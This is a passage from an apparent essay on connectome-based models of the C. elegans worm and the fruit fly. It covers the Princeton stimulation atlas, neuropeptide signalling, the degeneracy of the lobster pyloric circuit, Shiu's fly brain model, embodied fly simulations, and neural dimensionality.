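An experimenter can get around many of these gaps by activating one neuron and recording the responses of the others, as Dalrymple had planned to do. Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton eventually did this in the worm's head, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of the possible pairs in the head (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*).

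The experiment required a specially bred worm because the light that makes a calcium indicator glow can also trigger the proteins that experimenters use to activate neurons. Common combinations of the two therefore do not work well across a whole nervous system. *TWISP*, a paper named after the strain, describes the laboratory's solution. Each neuron in these worms makes a protein system that activates the cell under purple light, a calcium indicator that responds to a different colour, and coloured markers that help people identify the cell.

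The researchers immobilised each worm under a microscope and focused a laser on a spot the size of one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while filming activity throughout the head. They stimulated another neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and pooled the results from 113 worms. Each stimulation shows the responses of all the neurons in view, so the number of stimulations needed grows with the number of neurons rather than with the much larger number of pairs of neurons.

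Randi and colleagues called a pair of neurons functionally connected only if stimulating the first produced a consistent response in the second, compared with the changes they saw without stimulation. By this strict test, 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, were connected. Many of the other pairs also failed a separate test for reliably having no response, so they cannot be counted as unconnected. Functionally connected neurons need not share a synapse, because signals can travel through other neurons. The connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram.

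The responses partly followed the wiring. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond than neurons several steps away. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs reliably showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly where the wiring predicted almost no response.

Signals can take many routes between two neurons, so counting the synapses between them is not a fair test of the connectome. The team built a model of the whole network, with synapse strengths from the wiring diagram and signs estimated from gene expression, and stimulated its neurons one by one. The predicted responses had an R² below 0, which means they were less accurate than always guessing the average. The team then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The match improved but was still poor. Wrong strengths and signs therefore cannot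 fully explain the mismatch, unless the model's other assumptions, such as those about timing, are also badly wrong.

Gene expression correctly predicts whether some connections are excitatory or inhibitory, but not others. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, and the neuron OLL makes an acetylcholine receptor that lets chloride through. Biologists had therefore predicted that SAAD would inhibit OLL, and the experiment confirmed it. The neuron AFD, however, has the machinery to inhibit AIY with glutamate but excites it, because AFD also signals through a peptide.

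The measured responses were more useful than the wiring for predicting what the neurons do without stimulation. The models were tested on correlations, which measure how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, and the wiring-based model did somewhat better. A simulation built directly from the measured responses did best, although its best score depended on driving six neurons that the team had selected because they improved the match. Correlations also leave out the order of events, so a model can predict them correctly and still be unable to forecast what the worm will do next.

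The added proteins slowed the worms in these experiments to an average of 0.02 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for wild worms. The same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes with the opposite sign, presumably because the response depends on the worm's state and recent history. Stimulating one neuron at a time also cannot show how two inputs interact. The head has 188 neurons, so testing every pair would take 17,578 different double stimulations, each of which would need repeating.

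### Signals outside the synapses

Part of the mismatch comes from chemicals that neurons release away from their synapses. Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. Wiring diagrams leave out these connections because they don't depend on physical contact between the neurons.

Randi and colleagues tested the effect of peptides by repeating the experiment on 18 mutant worms with a defect in the release of peptides and some related chemicals. Fewer pairs of neurons were functionally connected in the mutants, and the responses matched the wiring better, though still not well. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it in normal worms activated three types of neuron that the wiring-based model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared.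 Across the whole dataset, 53 pairs had a reliable response in normal worms and reliably had none in mutants. Some of these signals took less than a second, although biologists had mostly thought of peptides as slow regulators of how excitable a neuron is.

Isabel Beets and colleagues tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptides and receptors outside the worm and in 2023 published 461 pairs in which the peptide activated the receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) turned these into a map in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They kept the pairs in which a low concentration of peptide was enough to activate the receptor, which left 92 combinations of a peptide gene and a receptor gene. Then they looked up which neurons express each gene and drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide and another within reach makes its receptor.

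The researchers had to decide what "within reach" meant. If peptides could act only on neurons touching the one that released them, every neuron with a receptor should touch a source of the matching peptide. For 21 of the 23 receptors examined, at least one neuron with the receptor did not, so they rejected that assumption. A looser rule, which confines each peptide to neurons with fibres in the same bundle, gives a network with 34 percent of all possible connections, compared with 2.5 percent for the synaptic network. Only 5 percent of the pairs connected by peptides also have a chemical synapse. On this map, the two CAN neurons exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system, although they have no chemical synapses.

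These are possible connections, since two neurons may have matching genes but never exchange enough peptide to matter. The 34 percent is far above the 6 percent of pairs that responded reliably in the Princeton experiment. The map also misses some real connections. *DeorphaNN*, a paper on software for matching peptides to receptors, gives the example of a receptor that no peptide in the original screen activated, though later experiments found a partner for it.

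Peptides are a good reason not to judge a brain's complexity by its number of neurons. The worm has at least 159 genes for peptide precursors and about 150 for known or likely peptide receptors. According to Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, these numbers are similar to those in humans. The worm's small size may even make it harder to model. Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling by diffusion may suit such a small animal particularly well, and that distance might make it slower or weaker in a larger brain.

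### Models of the whole worm

Most worm models get their missing values from optimisation, in which a program adjusts the unknown numbers until the model reproduces a chosen behaviour or recording. A group at Hiroshima University did this in 2004 with the worm's response to a poke on the head. Asterisk reports that the simulated worm responded to the poke but did little else.

OpenWorm aimed to simulate the worm by combining models of its parts. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, describe a modular system in which contributors can replace one component, such as the model of a neuron, without rewriting the rest. The project's 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how its members joined c302, which generates networks of model neurons, to Sibernetic, which simulates the worm's soft body in fluid or gel. The plan depended on measurements that mostly did not exist,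 and Asterisk blames this lack of data for the project's slow progress over the past ten years. OpenWorm has produced a framework for building worm models, but not yet a model that predicts what a worm will do.

OpenWorm's current documentation lists data for testing future models at several levels. Electrical recordings from touch neurons can test a model's individual cells, the Princeton measurements can test its network, and a database of worm behaviour can test its movement. A model could pass the movement test and fail the other two, because an incorrect network can still produce realistic crawling.

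BAAIWorm's developers did fit their 2024 model, which has many compartments per neuron. They repeatedly adjusted values such as connection weights and synaptic delays to match electrical properties observed in real worms, according to *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an announcement from their own institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center. They connected the network to a body built from 3,341 small solid blocks, with 96 muscles, and placed it in simulated fluid with a gradient of food. The food concentration around the worm drives the network, which contracts the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration. The announcement describes the network as the entire 302-neuron system, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 neurons.

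BAAIWorm reproduces the way a worm crawls, and altering the model's synapses changes how it moves. The comparison is with worms in general, and doesn't require the model to match a particular worm's movements for any set length of time. The model's developers also simplified its sensory input and expect it to need further work before it can handle more complex behaviour.

In a 2024 study that Zanichelli and colleagues summarise, Quilee Simeon and colleagues gave up biological detail to concentrate on forecasting. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each neuron's activity at the next time step from the activity so far. Predictions improved with more training data but were weak over longer periods.

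Predicting calcium signals one step ahead is relatively easy because they change slowly, so repeating the last value is often close. To forecast further, a model has to use its own prediction as input for the next one, so each error affects all later steps. An error that grows by 10 percent at each step doubles in about eight steps and is more than a hundred times as large after fifty.

*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a newer model that predicts the worm's movement from recorded neural activity. Each recording covers only some of the neurons, so instead of estimating how all of them affect one another, the model assumes that once the worm's behaviour is known, one neuron's activity provides no further information about another's. The model inferred the worm's changing body shape, and so its motion, from a recording withheld from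 training. It can also predict neural activity from body shape.

Withheld recordings are a proper test, and neither OpenWorm nor BAAIWorm has yet been tested this way. But this model takes its neural activity from the recording, whereas a simulated brain would have to generate it. This model also has no synapses, so it cannot predict how losing one would affect a worm.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers fewer neurons but includes their effects on one another. The model represents a core group of cells involved in forward and backward crawling. Its developers stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the resulting map of responses with the Princeton measurements. Without input, the model settles into a steady state in which the forward neurons are more active than the backward ones. A live worm left alone reverses from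 time to time, so the core group would need outside input to reproduce that behavior.

### A small circuit with many solutions

Work on the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters suggests that even a complete recording might not be enough to find the right values. Some of the ganglion's roughly 30 neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order, about every 1.5 seconds in the lobster. A pacemaker group fires first, then a single neuron called LP, then five to eight PY neurons. Physiologists have worked out how these cells connect. The chemical synapses are all inhibitory, and a cell released from inhibition rebounds with a burst of its own. LP rebounds sooner than the PY neurons, which helps set the order.

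Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set its synapses and cell properties to get this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for each group, and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels. Four of the synapses could have five different strengths and the three onto PY could have six, from zero up to a level that nearly fixes the receiving cell's voltage. The number of possible circuits is

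5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

The researchers simulated every circuit, which took several months on a computer cluster. In 4,047,375 circuits, or 20 percent, the cells fired in the right order. They then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as cycle length and the length of each burst. A circuit passed if all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 did, or 2.2 percent of the total.

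The circuits that passed had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1 percent of them. That synapse is weak in real animals too, so something about the circuit can be inferred from its rhythm.

The variety persists even under strict matching criteria. Prinz and colleagues picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and for each they looked for others that differed from it by less than 10 percent in all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and most synapses still covered the whole range of strengths. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports similar variety in a different type of model, where seven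 of 15 parameters covered more than 94 percent of their permitted range, even among circuits selected for similar timing.

Biologists use the term degeneracy when many different parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* attributes this to a circuit having far more parameters than its output has independent features, so that many settings must lead to the same output.

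As a simplified example, suppose a neuron's response equals the weight of its input multiplied by the cell's excitability. A cell with a weight of 2 and an excitability of 3 gives a response of 6, and so does one with a weight of 6 and an excitability of 1. Recording this response more often or more accurately cannot distinguish the two cells, but a drug that raises excitability by 1 can, because the responses become 2 × 4 = 8 and 6 × 2 = 12.

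A model that matches every recording can therefore fail as soon as conditions change, though it may withstand some changes better than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports on 100 pyloric models generated with different parameters but similar output. When each model was altered, the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels.

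Disturbing a circuit can help identify its parameters. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* cites work in which injecting current into a rhythmic network shifted its timing in ways that revealed the connection weights. Prinz and colleagues also point out that the pyloric circuit has to keep working when various chemicals change its cells and synapses. If they had also tested their circuits under those conditions, fewer might have passed.

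Lobsters might use only a narrow range of the settings that would work. As evidence that animals vary widely, Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same channel in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) found in laboratory experiments that adjusting synapses could make up for differences in the neurons' excitability. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich draw on their own experiments and models to question whether a database of simulated circuits can show how animals build real ones, and they consider the matter unsettled.

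Solutions are harder to search for in larger networks. Prinz's team could test every combination on their grid because there were only three cells. The worm has about 2,300 synaptic connections, and with five possible strengths for each, the number of combinations has 1,608 digits. But even with three cells, many different settings produced the same behaviour. This degeneracy helps anyone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour, but it is an obstacle to finding the animal's own settings or predicting what happens after an injury or a drug.

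### Too few people and tools that came too late

People who work on the worm often give a less discouraging reason for the slow progress. They say that few researchers have tried to model the whole animal, and those who did started before the necessary tools existed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any animal. OpenWorm and Dalrymple's project both began around 2010. According to Asterisk, the calcium indicators that became standard arrived between 2013 and 2015, and microscopes fast enough to follow activity through the worm's whole brain appeared in 2014 and 2015, by which time Dalrymple had stopped.

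The timing supports the argument about tools better than the argument about money. A count of emulation researchers is weak evidence of underfunding, since many other biologists study the worm and modellers use their data. A large budget also doesn't guarantee success. In 2013 the neuroscientist Henry Markram obtained about a billion euros from the European Union to simulate the human brain, and Asterisk describes his Human Brain Project as a notorious failure. However, the human brain is vastly larger than the worm's nervous system, and the project's goals were vague.

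The new tools are about ten years old. They made the Princeton measurements possible, and those measurements predict the worm's activity better than its wiring does. The tools also revealed more to model, including fast peptide signals and responses that change from trial to trial. Both explanations may be partly right, because peptide signalling is a property of the worm, but it remains poorly measured partly because of limited money and instruments.

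More data of the same kind would help to distinguish the two explanations. Modellers could keep their method fixed, add recordings and measure the prediction error on worms left out of training, over seconds and minutes as well as single steps. If the error keeps falling, the field has mainly lacked data. Simeon's results suggest this is the case for next-step predictions. If the error levels off well above the natural variation between repeated trials, more recordings will not solve the problem, and either the models are missing something or it cannot be identified from the recordings.

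A more demanding test would start by measuring the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual worms, as Zanichelli and colleagues recommend. A model fitted to these data should then predict the effects of disturbances that were not in the data. If it succeeds, a lack of tools and funding was the main obstacle. If several models fit all the data equally well but predict different responses to a new disturbance, the difficulty lies in the worm's degeneracy, and more money will help only if it pays for experiments that tell those models apart. The Princeton data already allow a small version of this test. A modeller could fit the responses of the 113 worms with normal peptide release, switch that release off in the model, and predict the responses of the 18 mutants.

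## What models of the fruit fly brain predict

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, described a model built from the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with only one adjustable number. Most of the predictions they checked against living flies were correct. The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system. Biologists have measured the strength of very few of its synapses, so a modeller has to guess many of the values that are also missing for the worm. If difficulty simply rose with the number of neurons, a model built from the fly's wiring should do worse than one built from the worm's.

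### From synapse counts to spikes

The model covers 127,400 neurons, every cell that had passed proofreading in an early release of the female brain map. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and all of them have identical properties. Two equations describe each one:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons, also in millivolts. The voltage moves towards V₀ + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, drops back to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each receiving neuron by the weight of the connection:

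w = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 millivolts

Because g decays before the voltage can fully respond, a single spike raises the voltage by at most about 16 percent of w. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so one spike makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least a little over 160 excitatory synapses. Over weaker connections, several spikes have to arrive close together.

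The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign, excitatory or inhibitory, comes from software that predicts the transmitter at every synapse from electron microscope images. If more than half of a neuron's outgoing synapses appear to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory. Otherwise it treats the neuron as excitatory. This rule is crude for the 7 percent of neurons that seem to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. It may also be wrong for some of the 24 percent that release glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit in flies. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

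The team took the voltages and time constants from earlier studies and tuned only the 0.275 millivolts. They chose the value at which sugar-sensing neurons, firing 100 times a second, drove a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's feeding tube, so the model already produced a feeding response to sugar before the tests began. But a single number cannot specify which of the 127,400 neurons take part in that response, and the model's accuracy depends little on the exact value. Lowering it by 30 percent, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced the share of correct predictions from 91 to 85 percent, and raising it by 30 percent reduced the share to 88 percent.

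### Predictions about feeding and grooming

The model's neurons are all silent until the researchers drive some of them with randomly timed spikes. They began with the sugar-sensing neurons on the fly's left side and simulated one second of activity 30 times. When they drove these neurons at 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons in the brain responded, and at 200 spikes a second, 455 did. They then activated the 200 most responsive neurons one by one to see which could make MN9 fire, and silenced each one during sugar stimulation to see which MN9 depended on. In the model, activating any one of 47 neurons was enough to make MN9 fire and start feeding, and MN9 also depended on 14 of these.

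Earlier experiments on flies found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis extend. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight made MN9 fire. Flies need five of the ten for a normal response to sugar, and the silencing runs identified three of those five.

For a larger test, the team used optogenetics, with fly strains that each produce a light-sensitive channel in one cell type so that red light activates it. They tested 106 cell types from the brain's feeding region in ten flies each and watched for movement of the rostrum, without knowing which strain they were scoring. The predictions came from model runs in which each cell type fired 50 times a second.

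| | Rostrum extended | Rostrum did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 types, or 95 percent. But so few types trigger the movement that answering "no" every time would have been right about 92, or 87 percent. The model's 11 positive predictions are better evidence, because ten were correct, and 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that move the rostrum. The model missed four of the 14 types that do. The score also depends on how strongly the researchers drive the cells. At 200 spikes a second, the model wrongly predicted movement for five more types.

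Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments and counted 91 percent as correct. Of the 58 predictions outside the optogenetic test, which covered 106 cell types, about 49 (84 percent) were correct. Many of those 58 concern the same motor neuron and the same few cell types, so they are not independent tests.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had linked one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, with attraction to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though less completely than bitter-sensing neurons did. The team then activated each group with light while offering flies sugar. Activating either group reduced proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons abolished it for a strong one, as the model had predicted. This prediction depends on the assumption that glutamate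 inhibits neurons.

The model also predicted that the responses to water and sugar would share many neurons. Five of six cell types that the model's water response depended on turned out to matter in thirsty flies. Another five cell types responded to water in the model but were not necessary for its water response, and four of them made no difference in flies either.

The team tested the model on the antennal grooming circuit, which they had not used to tune the constant. In the model, stimulating 147 antennal neurons that sense movement activated all four types of neuron that earlier experiments had placed in the circuit. Two groups of these sensory neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. Only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1 in the model, and calcium imaging in flies gave the same result, although the synapse counts alone might suggest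 that both groups would activate it. Three inhibitory neurons between JO-F and aBN1 may explain the difference. Silencing them in the model allowed JO-F to activate aBN1, but the team had not yet tried this in a fly.

Several of the model's failures have plausible causes. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a fly extend its proboscis, but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which in turn inhibits a third that drives MN9. In a fly, Phantom may work by quieting the second neuron, which lets the third fire. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but not in the model. When the team disrupted peptide processing in Usnea alone, flies responded as if the neuron were inactive. Usnea probably relies on a peptide, and the fly's wiring diagram, like the worm's, omits peptide signals.

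To check whether the model's results depended on the wiring, the team randomly shuffled the connection weights 100 times. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only one of the shuffled versions. The comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because the team had tuned the constant with it. Shuffled wiring is also a weak baseline. A simple rule such as "cells a few strong connections away from MN9 will activate it" would be a stronger one, especially on the 106 cell types.

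### Why feeding and grooming suit the model

Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because its whole path, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons, lies inside the brain map they used. To control walking, the brain sends commands through descending neurons to the ventral nerve cord, which the map does not include, and many of the descending neurons in the map are incomplete. Grooming also uses the legs, but the team could end their analysis of it at the descending neurons that trigger it.

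Both behaviours also have a simple outcome. A fly either extends its proboscis or does not, and a model can predict which even if its firing rates are very inaccurate. The team thinks the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and prefers to compare conditions, such as sugar with and without a bitter taste. To keep a walking fly balanced, a model would also need the right rates and timing from moment to moment.

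The model has no hunger, thirst or memory of earlier meals, and its neurons never fire without input. The experimenters limited the effect of these omissions by controlling the flies' state. They fixed the flies in place, kept them thirsty for the water tests and scored the response to light within five seconds. The omissions would matter much more in a free fly. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever neurons constantly inhibit one another or peptides carry much of the signal, and they cite the Princeton measurements in the worm as an example.

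Finally, biologists had studied both circuits for years, so the team knew which neurons to stimulate and which outputs to watch. Some evidence suggests the model also works for less-studied circuits. Sapkal and colleagues activated the model's walking neurons together with its sugar-sensing neurons, which are known to stop a fly from walking, and correctly identified neurons that control walking.

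### A complete nerve cord

The missing nerve cord is no longer an obstacle. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in Cell in September 2026, presents the first complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the institutes involved. The neck is intact, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs in a single animal.

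The word "complete" describes the connectome's neurons better than its synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, a 2025 preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, reports that software found 312 million receiving sites. It missed about a fifth of the real ones, and about a fifth of those it found were false. The team had identified the neurons on both sides of only 40.1 percent of the connections, or about 125 million. UKRI, the British agency that helped fund the project, gives the total as 124 million in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Most of the remaining connections end on small twigs that nobody has attached to a cell.

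Earlier fly connectomes were no more complete by this measure, so the one used in Shiu's model probably lacked a similar share of its connections. A model can compensate with a larger constant if the missing connections are spread fairly evenly across cell types, but no single constant will work if some types are missing far more than others.

Researchers have also mapped a female's brain and cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome*, by Bates, Phelps and colleagues, traces how the cells connect to muscles and organs. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes strong local loops between body parts and nearby neurons, and weaker long-range connections between the loops. This resembles the modules that Koch thought could make a large system easier to study. A modeller might be able to get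 one leg's loop right before connecting it to the others. But researchers identified the loops from anatomy, and a weak connection can still matter if it is active at the right moment.

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the wiring of the fly's nerve cord and activated its descending neurons in turn. The strongest driver of rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons was DNg100, which biologists already knew as a command neuron for walking. The researchers then removed cells from the simulated network until they had a minimal circuit that still produced the rhythm, made up of two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron. Simulating a large network thus led to a simple explanation of the rhythm, though a fly may also use other circuits to produce it.

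### Simulated bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a simulated brain controlling a simulated body. The claim prompted the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined three published components: a fly brain connectome, a model of part of the visual system and a model of the body called NeuroMechFly. It joined them with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In this case, the reward was for imitating a walking fly.

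Eon has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the walking comes from the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in the same way might also make it walk. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

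Janelia's researchers presented their own embodied fly at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. A Chinese newspaper report, 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes how they rebuilt the fly's body from high-resolution images. They linked each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the matching sensory neurons. They then used machine learning to work out how the connected cells affect one another. Members of the group had earlier predicted the activity of visual neurons in a similar way.

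When the researchers prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern like the one in live flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. These results are more informative than a realistic gait because they concern what happens inside the nervous system. However, the source gives no success rate and no comparison with a shuffled network, and other researchers were still waiting for the model's release. Helen Yang, who called the approach very promising, helped to build the connectome it uses. She is also an author of the female brain-and-cord map, so the model may well use that map rather than the new male one.

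### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Brunton and colleagues built their digital sphinx, the worm network that walks in a fly's body, in response to claims like Eon's. They set its weights from synapse counts and transmitters, much as Shiu's team had, but gave the neurons smoothly varying activity, like that of real worm neurons. They added a trained network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. It compressed the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers and expanded those into commands for 42 motors in the leg joints. Training rewarded movements that matched the recorded joint angles of real walking flies.

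The worm network's activity rose and fell in time with the steps because sensors in the moving legs fed a cyclic signal back into the network. Someone who saw only the video and the activity traces could easily have mistaken this rhythm for evidence that the worm's connectome contains a program for walking on six legs.

The reviewers for eLife accepted the warning but found gaps in the evidence. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would do just as well, but they did not test one. One reviewer asked them to test one or to shuffle the worm's connections. Others pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the worm's network might have supplied a real biological rhythm that the added network adapted to legs. Many kinds of circuit can also produce rhythms easily. The same method might fail for a task such as steering by sight.

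Another reviewer asked how the team would have known the model was useless if they had not deliberately made it absurd. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the sensors correctly, the walking would have looked just as good, and nothing in the trained model would obviously have shown whether the connectome mattered.

Given these objections, the worm's wiring may have contributed something. Realistic movement is still not a valid test of a brain model, because one clear counterexample shows that a body can walk convincingly with the wrong brain. This is possible because the trained network between brain and body can compensate for almost any error in the wiring. Shiu's model has no such network between the sugar neurons and MN9. The table shows which parts of each model come from a connectome and which parts its builders trained or supplied.

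| Model | From the wiring | Trained, fitted or added by hand | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu's brain model, 2024 | Synapse counts; signs from predicted transmitters | One fitted constant; identical cell properties from earlier studies | Published in Nature |
| Eon's fly, March 2026 | Brain connectome; part of the visual system | Links between brain and body, trained to imitate walking; body model | None; method unpublished |
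| Janelia's fly, November 2026 | Connections between neurons | Effects of cells on one another, inferred by machine learning; body model and its links to neurons | None; conference presentation |
| Digital sphinx, 2026 | Worm synapse counts and signs | Random sensory links; trained network for the legs; body model | Reviewed preprint in eLife, not yet revised |

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends using a random network as a routine control for such models. If a model with random wiring walks as well as one with the connectome, the walking is not evidence that the connectome's wiring matters. A more specific test would silence the same neuron in the model and in a fly, without retraining the model, and compare what goes wrong.

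### Comparing the worm and the fly

The fly model from Shiu's team got most of its predictions right, while the Princeton group's worm model, built in much the same way, did worse than a constant guess. This might suggest that the fly is easier to model than the worm.

The tests were very different, however. The Princeton group compared the size of responses between thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head. Shiu's team mostly asked whether a chosen cell would respond, or whether it would affect a chosen output, in two circuits that suit this kind of model. A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a motor neuron that fires five times a second from one that fires a hundred times a second. Neither group has tried the other's test. The fly model might do badly if tested against an atlas of responses across the whole brain, and the worm model might do respectably if it only had to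 predict which neurons make a worm back away from a touch.

People also expect more of a worm model than of a fly model. Critics want a digital worm to crawl, feed and learn like a real one for any length of time, whereas Shiu's fly model has no body and each run lasts one second. The Hiroshima model reproduces the worm's response to a poke, but nobody considers the worm solved because of that. Shiu's predictions are still the greater achievement, because the Hiroshima model's builders had fitted it to that response.

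Some of the fly's advantage may come from its biology. A spiking neuron sends nothing while its input stays below the threshold, so a small error in a weight often has no effect on the next cell. A worm neuron with a smoothly varying voltage can pass small errors on. This would make models of the fly's circuits less sensitive to errors in estimated weights. However, some fly neurons do not spike either, and Shiu's model does not distinguish them from those that do. Peptides may also matter less in the fly's larger brain, though Usnea suggests that they matter in at least some parts of it.

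Fly and worm researchers have different advantages. Fly researchers have strains that let them activate or silence one cell type at a time, and software that estimates the transmitter at each synapse. They also had a detailed account of feeding before anyone simulated it. Worm researchers have the wiring of a much smaller system and measured responses for most pairs of neurons in the head. These measurements make it easier to tell when a worm model is wrong.

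A comparison of only two species can't separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences. The fly has more neurons, but it also has more spiking cells, a newer map and an easier set of tests, and any of these could explain its better results. Size could even make the fly harder to model, with its other advantages outweighing that effect.

A fairer comparison would use the same method of setting the weights and the same scoring in several animals. The fruit fly larva is an obvious candidate because it has about 3,000 neurons and, according to MRC LMB, its connectome was completed in 2023. Larva and adult have the same genes, and biologists can use many of the same genetic tools on both. If the method worked much better in one than in the other on equally simple reflexes, size would be a more convincing explanation than it is for the difference between the worm and the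 fly. The larva's body and behaviour still differ from the adult's, so researchers would also need to repeat the comparison across circuits of different sizes within each animal.

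## Dimension, repetition and averaging in large networks

In many large networks, the activity of neurons rises and falls together, cells of one type have nearly the same properties, and errors in thousands of small inputs partly cancel. The number of neurons is therefore a worse guide to modelling difficulty than it would be if every neuron acted independently and had to be fitted separately. Theorists have worked out how much each of these features simplifies modelling and under what conditions.

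### Counting patterns instead of neurons

If two neurons always fire at the same rate, recording both gives two numbers at every moment, but one of them is redundant. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds this kind of redundancy in large recordings. It describes the activity at each moment as a sum of fixed patterns across the neurons, each multiplied by its current strength. The first pattern is the one whose strength varies most, the second is the one whose strength varies most while staying uncorrelated with the first's, and so on. A long recording has as many patterns as neurons, but the strengths of most patterns may hardly vary.

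The participation ratio summarises the variances in one number, the effective dimension:

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of one pattern's strength. If K patterns have equal variance and the rest have none, D is exactly K. Weak patterns add little to it. For example, take 1,000 neurons with ten patterns of variance 1 and 990 patterns of variance 0.001. The variances add up to 10.99 and their squares to 10.00099, so

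D = 10.99² / 10.00099 ≈ 12.1

The ten strong patterns account for 91 percent of the variance, so a model that predicted only those ten would capture most of the thousand neurons' activity.

Principal component analysis can miss simpler structure in neural activity. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, compares this structure to an origami crane, which takes up three dimensions although it is made from a flat sheet. His example is the grid cells of rats, which help the animal track its location. Principal component analysis of hundreds of these cells gives about six dimensions, but within those six the activity stays on a two-dimensional, doughnut-shaped surface. Position on that surface is enough to work out the rat's location very accurately. It is valid to say that the recording has two dimensions, six, or as many as there are recorded cells.

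### How many neurons to record

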